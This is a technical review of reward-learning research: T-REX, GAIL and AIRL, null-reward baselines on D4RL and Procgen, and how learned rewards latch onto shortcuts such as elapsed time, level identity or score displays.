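The team found a likely cause when they plotted the learned rewards over sample demonstrations. The models gave negative rewards to early steps and gradually higher rewards to later ones. The team calls this a "U" shape, and the running total of such rewards does trace a U. For example, rewards of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give running totals of −2, −3, −3, −2 and 0. The team concluded that the models had learned barely anything about the games, and that "later is better" could account for their accuracy.

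This is what one would expect if the rebuilt version kept the original timing rule, which makes elapsed time predict nearly every label. But elapsed time can also predict labels without the rule in games where better players survive longer. Suppose a bad demonstration lasts 100 steps, a good one lasts 300, and T-REX takes a random 50-step snippet from each. The bad snippet starts somewhere in the first 50 steps, and the good one somewhere in the first 250. The good snippet starts later 90% of the time, so a model that rewards only elapsed time ranks about 90% of such pairs correctly.

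In CoinRun, a model whose reward rises with time would often rate the worse player higher. In the original version of the game, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, a level ends when the player dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 steps. A skilled player may finish quickly, while a player stuck behind an obstacle can wander until time runs out and score nothing. Such misrankings may explain some of the negative correlations, although the team doesn't link them to particular games.

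It may also help explain the poor policies. If the team kept T-REX's sigmoid function, the agent received a positive reward at every step, and collecting the coin would have ended those rewards. An agent could then get more total reward by avoiding the coin.

The team was unsure how the models could tell early steps from late ones on unfamiliar levels. They mainly suspected the backgrounds, because Procgen uses a limited number of them, and considered removing them. A background that looks the same throughout a level cannot show how much time has passed, but other features might. In BigFish, for example, the player's fish grows as it eats, so its size roughly indicates the time. This shortcut overlaps with the real goal, because a bigger fish has eaten more.

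### Survival in the Atari results

After rereading the T-REX paper, Makiievskyi and colleagues also came to doubt its results. They saw little sign that the Atari agents had learned anything except to survive longer, which usually goes with a higher score in those games.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) offers some support for this. It used the same 12 demonstrations per game to train a relative of T-REX that infers many plausible rewards instead of one and averages their predictions. In Beam Rider, the method correctly ranked four partly trained policies that scored between 481 and 2,587 points, with predicted totals from 17.1 to 57.6. But it predicted a total of 102.5 for a policy that did nothing and had a true score of 0. That policy had survived for 99,994 steps, until the Atari emulator stopped the game.

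The learned reward looks better when these totals are divided by game length. The best of the four policies received about 0.019 per step and the idle policy about 0.001, so the reward did distinguish good play from idling. But the idle policy's game lasted more than 30 times as long, so its total was higher.

The same thing happened in Breakout with a policy that never released the ball. The researchers then added two ranked demonstrations, one of this idle policy and one of a policy that scored about 400 points. The idle policy's predicted total fell from 41.2 to −5.0.

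*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes a similar problem with D-REX, a successor to T-REX that generates its own ranked demonstrations. D-REX trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, then adds increasing amounts of random action, assuming that more noise means worse play. The learned reward function often gave the agent a small reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes remained at the start screen to collect it. The researchers prevented this by adding a few demonstrations of doing nothing and ranking them last.

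Even so, the claim that T-REX agents learned only to survive is too strong. In Enduro, an agent can make the game last indefinitely by doing nothing, so a constant reward for staying alive doesn't teach it to race. The T-REX agent scored 587 in Enduro, seven times the score of the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues also found that the Enduro screen with the highest predicted reward showed the player's car passing another.

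### Why the Procgen version may have failed

The most obvious explanation is the variety of the levels. *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments* (2020) argues that when levels vary and demonstrations are too few, a learned reward overfits to the trajectories in the data. It proposes collecting demonstrations on only a small, fixed set of levels. But unlike T-REX, the IRL it studies learns from expert play without a ranking, so the paper only makes this explanation plausible for T-REX.

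One of the project's experiments is evidence that variety was not the whole explanation. Makiievskyi and colleagues replaced the inherited labels with the true reward earned in each snippet, which T-REX would not normally have. The levels were still generated, but results improved a lot in several games. The draft has no figures for this improvement either, but the result suggests that the reward network could handle varied levels when the snippets were labeled accurately.

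The experiment doesn't show whether random label errors or the time shortcut caused the damage, because true snippet rewards reduce both problems. When the training signal depends on what happens in a snippet, elapsed time predicts that signal less well.

Inherited labels are especially poor in CoinRun, where the coin is the only reward. Any snippet that ends before the player reaches the coin has a true reward of 0, so most pairs of snippets are ties, but the inherited labels still mark one snippet as better. In Breakout or Space Invaders, a good player scores points throughout the game, so more snippets contain rewards.

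Snippets can also fail in a fixed game. In Enduro, Brown and colleagues found that agents trained with short snippets scored no points. They got their 587 points by using 2,000 pairs of nearly complete demonstrations, keeping only every third to sixth frame. The Procgen results may therefore partly reflect a weakness that T-REX already had on Atari.

In FruitBot, the predicted reward rose when the agent picked up fruit but didn't fall when it picked up an item that lowered the score. This problem remained even with true snippet rewards. The team suggested that the demonstrations may have contained too few examples of agents picking up such items, because trained agents mostly avoid them. The team found this explanation unsatisfying, because they had deliberately included poor demonstrations, and adding more didn't help in preliminary tests.

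Having the right kind of bad demonstrations may matter more than having many of them, as it seems to have in Breakout. But the team had not ruled out a coding error, and FruitBot gives some reason to suspect one, because its true snippet rewards included the penalties and the network should have had at least some chance to learn them.

Accurate reward models have also produced poor policies outside generated levels. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found this in three simulated robot tasks. They trained reward models on 52,326 comparisons of whole trajectories, with labels based on the true reward, so there was no snippet noise. The models were 93% to 98% accurate on held-out comparisons. Policies trained on them succeeded in 10% of attempts at reaching a target, 60% at feeding a patient and 1% at scratching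 an itch, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for policies trained on the true reward.

The feeding task shows how this can happen. A robot arm has to bring a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in most of the training data the spoon approached from the front. The reward model learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave even more reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head. Held-out comparisons did not reveal the error because they rarely included a spoon behind the head. Elapsed time could similarly correlate with better play in T-REX's demonstrations and then mislead a new policy.

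Tien and colleagues also simulated people who make errors when comparing trajectories. Test accuracy stayed high, but the trained policies became much worse. The errors in T-REX's inherited labels follow a different pattern, but they might do similar damage without lowering test accuracy much.

The time shortcut is the best-supported explanation for the Procgen results, because the team saw it directly in the plots. The snippet labels probably encouraged it, and varied levels may have made the real goal harder to learn. The project does not show that memorized levels inflated T-REX's Atari scores.

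Two controls could have helped identify the cause of the failure. The team planned to run its own version of T-REX on Atari, where a failure to match the published results would have suggested a bug. It also built fixed sequences of Procgen levels, much as Cobbe and colleagues had done to study memorization by policies. If T-REX had worked on the fixed sequences and failed on varied ones, level variety would have been the likely cause. If it had failed on both, the snippet labels, the choice of games or the code would have been more likely causes. The draft reports no solid results from the fixed sequences. The public code repository of Makiievskyi and colleagues describes work on two reward-learning methods in the same four games but does not include results for either.

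## Benchmarks that a constant reward can solve

A simpler control works on any benchmark and requires only one more training run. Researchers train a second agent with a null reward, such as 1 point for every step, instead of the learned reward. If this agent does about as well as the first, the first agent's score is little evidence that the learned reward was right.

Agents trained with null rewards do surprisingly well on several popular simulated robot tasks, for two reasons. When an agent learns online, by acting in the environment, the rule for ending an attempt can reveal the task. When it learns offline, from recordings, the recordings may already show how to do the task.

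### Episodes that end early

An episode is one attempt at a task. In Hopper, the one-legged robot task, the standard episode ends when the robot falls. An agent that gets a constant reward c at every step and stays up for N steps earns a total reward, or return, of c × N. If c is 1, an agent that falls after 50 steps gets 50 points and one that stays up for 1,000 steps gets 1,000, so training teaches the robot to stay upright. If c is −1, the best policy is to fall over immediately. Because the reward is the same at every step, the agent learns whether to fall only through the designer's rule for ending the episode and the sign of c.

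Which sign works depends on what ends the episode. In CartPole, as in Hopper, the episode ends when the agent fails, so a positive constant works. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, the episode ends when the agent succeeds, so the constant must be negative. Learning a single bit, the sign of the reward, is enough to solve either task, as noted in the documentation of imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning algorithms.

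To keep episode endings from giving the agent information about the task, Christiano and colleagues penalized falls in their robot tasks instead of ending the episode. In Atari, they hid every signal that the agent had lost a life or that the game had ended, so each game looked like one endless episode. The agent then had to learn from comparisons that dying was bad.

### Rewards that are always positive

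Some methods have a built-in bias toward rewards of one sign. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a network called the discriminator estimates the probability D that a given step came from an expert's demonstrations rather than from the agent. The agent gets a higher reward for steps that look like the expert's. One common formula for the reward is −log(1 − D), which gives 0.11 when D is 0.1 and 2.30 when D is 0.9. Another is log D, which gives −2.30 and −0.11. The first formula never goes below zero, so it always rewards the agent for prolonging the episode, while the second never goes above zero, so it always rewards the agent for ending it.

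In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much of GAIL's performance could come from its reward formula alone. They fixed an untrained discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every step in Hopper earned the same positive reward, about 0.69. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, a third of the expert's score. It also beat behavioral cloning, which trains a policy to copy the expert's recorded actions.

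Hopper's standard reward includes 1 point per step for staying upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a robot that stood still would also score about 1,000. The constant reward probably taught the agent little more than to stay upright, which was enough for a third of the expert's score.

A positive reward does harm on tasks that should be finished quickly. In an example from the same paper, an expert goes from A to B and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Another agent goes from A to B, returns to A, and goes to B again before reaching the goal. An optimal discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the step from A to B, 2/3 for the step to the goal and 0 for the step back, which makes the rewards 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the expert's route earns 1.78 and the detour 2.44, so the agent does better by looping. In two simulated robot-arm tasks in which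 the arm had to move blocks or reach them quickly, an agent with this reward failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations.

In *DERAIL*, Freire, Gleave and colleagues (2020) built two small tasks that expose the bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps, or enter a third state that ends the episode. In EarlyTerm+, the agent earns 1 point per step, so it should keep going. In EarlyTerm−, it loses 1 point per step, so it should end the episode early. The team ran three public implementations of GAIL 15 times each. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random play on EarlyTerm−, while the third did the opposite. On a task like Hopper, the first two would have an advantage unrelated to how well they learn rewards.

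On the same tasks, the implementation of Christiano and colleagues' preference-learning method compared segments of equal length. Every step had the same reward, so every comparison was a tie. The reward network had nothing to learn from and kept the reward given by its random starting weights. Some runs with this untrained reward model still reached expert performance, while others did no better than random play.

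### Fixed-length episodes

Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, which most implementations had implicitly set to zero. If the expert never falls, the discriminator can learn to give a low reward for having fallen. With this change and a more efficient training algorithm, the robot arm quickly learned from the human demonstrations.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) notes that the remedy can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them count as success. A more basic objection, made in the documentation of the imitation library, is that correcting the bias does not remove the information in the ending and only gives every algorithm an equal chance to exploit it.

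Fixing the episode length prevents a constant reward from solving a benchmark. If every episode lasts T steps, a constant reward c gives every policy the same return, c × T, so the agent has no reason to choose one policy over another. In Hopper, the episode then continues after the robot falls, and only an informative reward can teach it to stay up.

*seals User Guide* (Gleave, Freire and colleagues, 2020) describes standard tasks rebuilt along these lines, without informative endings or visible scores. *imitation* (2022) benchmarks the imitation library's algorithms on these versions. Hopper, Ant and Walker needed a change to stop them from ending early, which HalfCheetah and Swimmer never did. By default, the library raises an error if a user tries to train GAIL or preference learning on episodes of varying length.

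Fixed-length episodes slow training because the agent spends many steps acting after the outcome is settled. According to the library's documentation, early endings are acceptable when they reveal only a small part of a hard task. For example, if a robot must solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when it falls over, the ending reveals that falling is bad but nothing about the cube. Researchers who use such endings should disclose that they leak information about the task.

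### D4RL without its rewards

In offline RL, the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behavior, with a reward for each step, and never acts during training. This suits robots and medicine, where trial and error is slow or dangerous. The most popular test datasets come from D4RL, a collection released in 2020. It has several datasets for each robot, named after the policy that produced the data. "Expert" data comes from a well-trained policy, "medium" data from a partly trained one, and "random" data from random actions. "Medium-replay" data contains everything the partly trained agent did on its way to that level, and "medium-expert" data mixes medium and expert data.

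In offline preference learning, researchers hide the recorded rewards, fit a reward model to comparisons of recorded segments, and use that model to label every step for an ordinary offline RL algorithm.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, checked whether the labels mattered. They trained agents on 17 D4RL datasets with the true rewards, with zero at every step, and with the dataset's average reward at every step. They tried four algorithms and published full results for one, Advantage Weighted Regression (AWR), averaged over three runs. To summarize the results, they defined a degradation percentage:

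degradation = max(GT − max(AVG, ZERO, RANDOM), 0) / [GT − min(AVG, ZERO, RANDOM)] × 100%

GT is the score of the agent trained on the ground-truth reward, and AVG and ZERO are the scores with the two constant rewards. RANDOM appears to be the score of a policy that acts at random, since it is the same for every dataset of a given robot. The numerator is GT minus the score of the best uninformed alternative, and the denominator is GT minus the score of the worst.

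In Maze2D-Umaze, an agent steers a ball through a small maze to a target. It scored 104.4 with the true reward, 56.5 with the average reward and 55.0 with zero reward, while random actions scored 49.5. The degradation is (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or about 87%. In Hopper-medium, the agent scored 1,152.1 with the true reward and 1,192.8 with the average reward. The numerator would be negative, so the formula sets it to zero and the degradation is 0%.

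Shin and colleagues set the threshold for a useful reward-learning task at 20%. By their count, five datasets passed: two mazes, the traffic task Flow-merge, HalfCheetah-random, and Kitchen-complete, in which a robot arm operates kitchen appliances. All five Hopper datasets and the other four HalfCheetah datasets failed.

Two of the passes are doubtful. HalfCheetah-random comes to 19.98% before rounding and would have failed the 25% threshold in an earlier version of the work, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (Shin, Brown and Dragan, 2021). The Kitchen scores are published to only one decimal place, so readers cannot check the stated 25% for Kitchen-complete, which scored 0.3 with both the true reward and a zero reward. The published 16.7% for Kitchen-mixed doesn't follow from the published scores, because the average reward scored higher than the true one, 0.5 to 0.3.

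AWR's design explains part of the result. It trains the policy to repeat recorded actions, weighting each by exp(A/β), where A is the total reward that followed the action minus the total the algorithm predicted, and β is a fixed setting. When all rewards are zero, every A is zero and every weight is exp(0) = 1, so the policy copies all the recorded actions equally, which is behavioral cloning. When the reward is a positive constant, longer recordings collect more total reward, so their actions get more weight. In Hopper, these are the recordings in which the robot stayed up.

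Shin and colleagues conclude that a trivial reward often gives expert performance when the data is all expert, but their HalfCheetah results are less clear. With the true reward, AWR scored 467.8 on the expert data and 4,096.0 on the medium data. The constant rewards therefore matched a poor result on the expert data, and the 0% degradation may be due more to a weak algorithm than to a dataset that makes rewards unnecessary.

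### What preference learning added

The team then ran its own preference-learning method on all these datasets except Flow-ring, a second traffic task. The method chose pairs of segments on which several reward networks disagreed, and a program compared the segments in each pair using the true reward. In the table, 100 is the score with the true reward and 0 is the score of a random policy. The constant-reward column shows the audit's results on the same scale.

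| Dataset | Degradation | Better of the two constant rewards | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D-Umaze | 87% | 13 | 94 |
| Maze2D-Medium | 86% | −11 | 86 |
| Flow-merge-random | 58% | −73 | 89 |
| Kitchen-complete | 25% | about 75 | 105 |
| HalfCheetah-random | 20% | 80 | 114 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | 3% | 97 | 103 |
| Hopper-medium | 0% | 104 | 94 |
| Hopper-medium-replay | 0% | 108 | 98 |

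In the mazes, 10 to 15 comparisons were enough to raise the agent's score most of the way from that of a random policy to that of the true reward, and no constant reward came close. This is good evidence that the reward model had learned something about the target. On Hopper-medium, a score of 94 would look equally impressive in a paper that left out the constant-reward results, even though the agent would have scored higher with a constant reward and no reward model.

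Choosing pairs by disagreement didn't always help. In Flow-merge, reward models trained on randomly chosen pairs scored 110. The Kitchen result is also noisy. It rises from 105 to 138.5 when the average gives less weight to extreme runs.

Shin and colleagues also designed tasks that copying cannot solve. In one, they modified CartPole so that the pole could swing all the way around, then recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions, each 200 steps long. They used different preferences to train three policies from this same dataset, one to balance the pole, one to spin it clockwise, and one to spin it counterclockwise. The pole stayed balanced for an average of 23 steps per episode in the recordings and 111 under the trained policy. Clockwise spinning rose from 71 steps to 128, and counterclockwise spinning from 72 to 190. A null reward could not have produced all three behaviors, because it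 gives the algorithm no way to tell the goals apart.

### Why offline RL tolerates wrong rewards

Copying only partly explains the D4RL results. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents using five other algorithms in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Besides the true reward, they used zero, random numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward with its sign reversed. The reversed reward is worse than a null reward because it rewards the agent for doing the opposite of the task. On the Hopper datasets, agents trained on these wrong rewards often outperformed both behavioral cloning and the policy that had produced the data. Some even outperformed agents trained on the true reward.

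Li and colleagues attribute this to two things acting together. The first is pessimism. An offline agent can't try an action to see what happens, so most algorithms assume that unfamiliar actions turn out badly. One way is to subtract a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the value of an action that appears n times in the data. An action recorded 100 times gets a tenth of the penalty of an action recorded once. If all rewards are zero, only these penalties distinguish one action from another, and the agent learns to stay in situations that the data covers well for as long as it can. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

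The second is a bias in the data. Recordings of Hopper stop when the robot falls, so longer recordings usually have higher scores, and an agent that stays within the recorded situations stays upright. The team removed the final, failing step of each recording before training on wrong rewards, so the agents could not have learned from the fall.

In a small grid world, the agent should reach a key and avoid lava. Recordings ended early when the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. Behavioral cloning failed because it also copied the bad moves, but a pessimistic algorithm learned the same policy from all three wrong rewards and reached the key each time.

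Wrong rewards stopped working when the data lacked this bias. Every HalfCheetah recording is 1,000 steps long, and agents trained on that data with wrong rewards mostly did no better than behavioral cloning. The medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d contains many kinds of behavior, so an agent can stay within it and still perform badly. On those datasets, the true reward generally gave better results than wrong rewards.

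This partly contradicts Shin and colleagues' audit, in which Hopper-medium-replay had a degradation of 0%. The two studies used different algorithms, and AWR apparently made little use of the true reward on that dataset. The degradation percentage therefore depends on the algorithm as well as the dataset. A task that fails the check with AWR may still distinguish good rewards from bad ones with a stronger algorithm, which is a reason to rerun the null-reward baseline for each new method.

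Li and colleagues propose measuring the bias by dividing the best achievable return by the gap between that return and the worst of the three wrong-reward results. If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three is 80, the measure is 100 / 20, or 5. If the worst is 20, it is 100 / 80, or 1.25. The measure shows whether an agent trained on a dataset can do well even with a badly wrong reward. Shin and colleagues' comparison with the best constant reward seems more useful for grading a reward model, because a learned reward has to beat that constant's score.

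### The same datasets in 2025 and 2026

Papers on offline preference learning still report results on datasets that failed the audit. *Diffusion Classifier-Driven Reward for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert versions of HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) includes Hopper-medium-replay. *PrefMoE* (2026) and *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both use medium-replay and medium-expert data from D4RL's robot tasks.

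Researchers probably keep using these datasets partly because public collections of human comparisons already exist for them, while a new task would require collecting new labels. Several papers reuse these collections. The one used in *Similarity as Reward Alignment* has 500 pairs each for the Hopper and Walker2d replay data and 100 for each of the other datasets.

Some of these choices are more doubtful than others. Li and colleagues' results suggest that rewards matter on the medium-replay data if the algorithm is good enough. Hopper-medium-expert is harder to defend, because a constant reward came within about 1% of the true one in the audit. Walker2d wasn't in the audit, but most of its datasets have the same link between length and score as Hopper's.

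Both papers from 2026 also test on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a button, but this doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Li and colleagues built datasets for 15 Meta-World tasks from scripted controllers. Two of their five algorithms generally matched or beat behavioral cloning even when trained with wrong rewards.

### The case for keeping these tasks

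The failed tasks could still be defended as tests of policy learning, which is their original purpose. D4RL was designed to show which algorithms learn the best behavior from fixed data. Someone who needs a working controller may not care whether its quality comes from the reward, the recordings or the algorithm's caution. Shin and colleagues' criticism is compatible with this defense, since they call the tasks unsuitable only for evaluating learned rewards. Li and colleagues even see a practical benefit, because carefully selected data could partly substitute for good rewards where those are hard to obtain.

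The reply is reasonable for comparing complete systems, but weaker for comparing algorithms. Li and colleagues point out that biased data gives some algorithms a hidden advantage, because they perform well without using the reward. A high score on Hopper-medium could come from maximizing reward well or from a strong tendency to stay within the data. They recommend training every offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate these explanations.

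The distinction matters in practice because data can also be biased against what the user wants. Suppose a warehouse records only its slowest and most cautious robots, but the owner wants speed. A pessimistic algorithm would keep to the slow behavior even with a correct reward, and a benchmark like Hopper-medium, where cautious behavior also succeeds, would not reveal this problem.

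## Reward models that recognize the level instead of the behavior

A reward model can memorize training levels even on a benchmark that no constant reward can solve. It may learn any feature that separates good examples from bad ones, including the level they come from. If it learns to recognize the level, the agent trains on a reward it can't affect, because it doesn't choose its level.

The problem is easiest to see in adversarial methods such as GAIL, where a discriminator is trained to distinguish the expert's steps from the learner's. GAIL leaves no usable reward after training, because once the learner plays exactly like the expert, an ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 for every step, which carries no information about the task. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) introduced AIRL, which restructures the discriminator so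 that a reward remains when training ends. An experiment on rewards that memorize levels builds on AIRL.

### The AIRL discriminator

AIRL repeats four steps. The current policy plays, the discriminator trains to separate its steps from the expert's, the program computes a new reward from the discriminator, and the policy trains on that reward. A network assigns each step a number f, which the program compares with π(a|s), the probability that the current policy takes action a in situation s:

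D = exp(f) / [exp(f) + π(a|s)]

As in GAIL, D estimates the probability that the step came from the expert. Suppose the learner jumps at a patch of spikes 20% of the time, and exp(f) for that jump is 0.6. Then D is 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The learner's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a|s). Here the reward is 1.10, so the learner starts to jump more often. When it jumps 60% of the time, D is 0.5 and the reward is zero, but f still encodes the expert's 60% jump rate.

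This f would be a poor reward in another level, because it describes the expert's habits in this one. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

f = g(s) + [γh(s′) − h(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is a discount slightly below 1. The first part, g, is the reward to keep, and it depends only on the current situation. The part in brackets is the shaping term, which rewards the agent for moving to a more promising situation. Suppose h is 1, 2, 3 and 4 on the four squares of a corridor, with a coin on the last square, and ignore the discount. The shaping term adds 1 for a step to the right and subtracts 1 for a step to the left, so it adds up to 3 on every route from the first square to the last, even with detours. Shaping terms like this can speed up learning, but Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that they never change which policy is best. For the same reason, demonstrations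 of good play aren't enough to separate g from the shaping term.

A reward that depends on the action can mislead the agent when the level changes. It might give 1 point for pressing "right" on the second square because that used to lead towards the coin. If a new level has a wall there, pressing "right" leads nowhere but still earns the point, so the agent can stand at the wall and collect points. In AIRL, h should capture the hints so that researchers can discard it and keep g. Fu and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained g equals the true reward plus a constant if the environment is deterministic, its situations are sufficiently connected and the true reward depends only on the situation.

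"Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" tested its method, AIRL, by changing the environment after learning the reward. In one task, a wall forced the agent around the left side of a maze during training and around the right side in the test. Only agents trained on an AIRL reward that depended only on the situation reached the goal consistently. In another task, a simulated four-legged robot lost the use of its two front legs. A new agent trained on the AIRL reward learned to turn and crawl on its hind legs, and scored 130.3. An agent trained on the true reward scored 315.5, and a policy that GAIL had trained on the healthy robot scored −58.8.

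This difference did not appear on the standard benchmarks, where nothing changed between training and testing. With the unmodified robot, GAIL scored 1,358.7 and AIRL scored 1,238.6. Fu and colleagues remark that using such benchmarks is, in a sense, "testing on the training set". On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 891.9 when its reward could depend only on the state, about half of the 1,839.8 it scored when the reward could also depend on the action.

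### Counting objects and enemies

In *Demonstration-efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Procedurally Generated Environments*, Sestini, Kuhnle and Bagdanov use a toy example to explain why plain AIRL has trouble in games that generate a new level for every attempt. Suppose a generator places 1 to 10 objects and 1 to 6 enemies in each level, which makes 60 combinations. The expert plays three levels, one with 3 objects and 4 enemies, one with 5 and 1, and one with 7 and 2. The learner then plays a level with 1 object and 4 enemies. The discriminator can identify this attempt as the learner's from the number of objects and enemies alone, whatever moves the learner makes.

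If all 60 combinations are equally likely, the learner's level matches one of the expert's only 5% of the time. A discriminator that only counted would correctly classify every expert recording and about 95% of the learner's attempts. The learner would get a low reward on nearly every level, however well it played. More demonstrations would cover more combinations, but a real game has far more than 60.

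The remedy is to have the learner play the same levels as the expert. In demonstration-efficient AIRL (DE-AIRL), Sestini and colleagues pick a small, fixed set of generated levels, called seed levels, record one demonstration on each, and run AIRL only on those. The expert and the learner then face the same objects and enemies, so the discriminator can't distinguish them by counting what is in the level and has to use their behavior. The researchers then freeze the reward and use it to train a new agent on the full generator.

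As further safeguards, DE-AIRL gives every episode the same length and trains the discriminator on attempts by earlier policies as well as the current one. The final agent uses a reward model from before the end of training, in case the last one has overfitted.

### Forty seed levels

The main test used MiniGrid, a set of simple grid worlds. The agent had to pass through two or three rooms connected by doors to reach a goal, with a random layout each time. It earned 1 point for every step it spent on the goal, in episodes of up to 30 steps. The expert was a PPO agent trained on the true reward.

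A reward learned from 40 demonstrations on 40 seed levels trained new agents to near-expert performance on the full generator. With 30 seed levels, the reward trained good agents on those levels but not on the generator. When the researchers ran AIRL directly on the generator, 40 demonstrations produced a poor reward, and the discriminator's error quickly fell to almost zero, as one would expect if the discriminator was recognizing levels. AIRL on the generator also failed with 100 demonstrations and came close to the expert only with 1,000.

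The team repeated the experiment on three tasks in DeepCrawl, a dungeon game on a 10-by-10 grid. In Potions, the agent has to collect red potions and avoid other items. In Maze, it has to reach a motionless enemy among obstacles, and in Ranged Attack, it has to hit an enemy only from a distance. Twenty seed levels were enough for Potions and Maze, and ten for Ranged Attack. Plain AIRL on the generator failed all three tasks with 100 demonstrations. With 1,000, it matched the seed-level method on Potions and Maze but not on Ranged Attack.

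Sestini and colleagues also trained policies with GAIL on the seed levels and ran them on levels from the full generator. The table gives average true scores over 100 episodes on those levels. DE-AIRL used 40 seed levels in MiniGrid and 20 in DeepCrawl.

| Task | DE-AIRL | GAIL, same number of seed levels | GAIL, 100 seed levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid rooms | 12.19 | 9.00 | 9.21 |
| Potions | 3.78 | 1.71 | 2.38 |
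| Maze | 141.87 | 33.77 | 66.00 |
| Ranged Attack | 2.30 | 1.01 | 1.11 |

In Maze, the agent earns 10 points for each step near the goal. Judging by their scores, the DE-AIRL agent spent about 14 of its 20 steps there and the GAIL agent about 3, even though the GAIL policy had performed nearly as well as the expert on its 20 seed levels. The CoinRun and Procgen experiments showed the same kind of policy memorization.

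The shaping term also seems to matter. Without it, AIRL performed worse than the full method even on the seed levels. Sestini and colleagues suggest that the reward could no longer handle the differences between levels.

These results complicate the advice to train on as many levels as possible. Procgen policies needed 500 to 1,000 levels before they began to generalize, but here 40 fixed levels produced a better reward than an unlimited supply did with the same number of demonstrations. The small set worked because the expert and the learner shared it, so the reward model couldn't use the level to tell them apart. A set of 30 levels was still too small, apparently because the reward came to depend on features of those levels, and adding 10 more fixed the problem.

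The same reasoning applies to preference learning. If both clips in a comparison come from the same level, the level can't explain why one is better. Makiievskyi and colleagues recorded every Procgen demonstration on a different level. A network trained on only nine demonstrations could therefore, in principle, have learned to recognize each level and output its rank, though nobody has tested whether it did.

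DE-AIRL has only been shown to work on small games, in which the reward network received the type of object on each tile instead of an image. Sestini and colleagues also point out that the number of seed levels needed is unknown before training. Someone without a ground-truth reward would have trouble telling that 30 levels were too few.

### Coincidences in the data

Sharing levels doesn't help when a misleading feature comes from the game itself. Michaud and colleagues found such a case by blurring one part of the screen at a time and measuring how much the predicted reward changed. Their Seaquest network depended mostly on the score display, but a network trained the same way on Breakout depended mostly on the ball. The networks differed because Seaquest updates its display in the same step that the player scores, while Breakout updates it one step later, too late to help predict the reward.

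When the researchers removed the display, the Breakout network's output stayed the same and the Seaquest network's became very noisy. They then trained policies on both networks.

| Game | Score display | Policy trained on true reward | Policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | Shown | 360.3 | 141.9 |
| Breakout | Removed | 258.5 | 90.1 |
| Seaquest | Shown | 1,746.0 | 712.0 |
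| Seaquest | Removed | 934.0 | 540.0 |

No one could have identified the damaged reward network from the policy scores. Removing the display lowered the learned-reward score by 24% in Seaquest, where the reward had become noisy, and by 37% in Breakout, where it hadn't changed. Scores also fell with the true reward, which doesn't depend on the display, so much of the decline must have another cause.

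Tien and colleagues studied coincidences that ruin the policy. To check whether the training algorithm caused the failures in reaching, feeding and scratching, they used each learned reward to score two policies, one trained on that reward and one trained on the true reward. The policy trained on the learned reward scored higher every time. In the reaching task, it scored 45.0 under the learned reward but −42.7 under the true reward, while the policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4 and −5.6. The algorithm had therefore maximized the learned reward successfully, and the failures occurred because that reward was wrong.

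In that task, a two-jointed arm was supposed to move its tip to a target, but the trained policy folded the arm and spun it as fast as possible. Joint speed correlated slightly with reward in the training data, so the network had given speed a small positive weight. That did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the policy could spin the arm far faster than any arm in the data, and at those speeds the speed term outweighed everything else.

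Removing irrelevant inputs such as joint speed from the reward model greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't fix the feeding policy, because the reward model needed the input it misused there, the spoon's position relative to the mouth. Hiding a relevant input was even worse. When the reward model couldn't observe the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled its contents, and it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant inputs. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, even though the policy didn't observe the food.

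A larger reward network did not reliably help either. In one comparison, it was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training behavior (a distance of 0.210 versus 0.233, where 0 is a perfect match), but further from it on the behavior that the policies produced (0.707 versus 0.598).

Tien and colleagues tried to correct these errors by adding new comparisons, which can work in the loop of Christiano and colleagues. In each of 50 rounds, they added comparisons that involved ten new attempts by the latest policy. The policy remained poor, although test error stayed very low.

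HalfCheetah was an exception. Its reward model scored a bad policy above a good one when trained on 780 comparisons, but ranked them correctly when trained on 52,326, and the remaining poor performance seemed to come from the RL algorithm. Tien and colleagues attribute this to the simple true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed. Success on HalfCheetah is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on tasks such as feeding.

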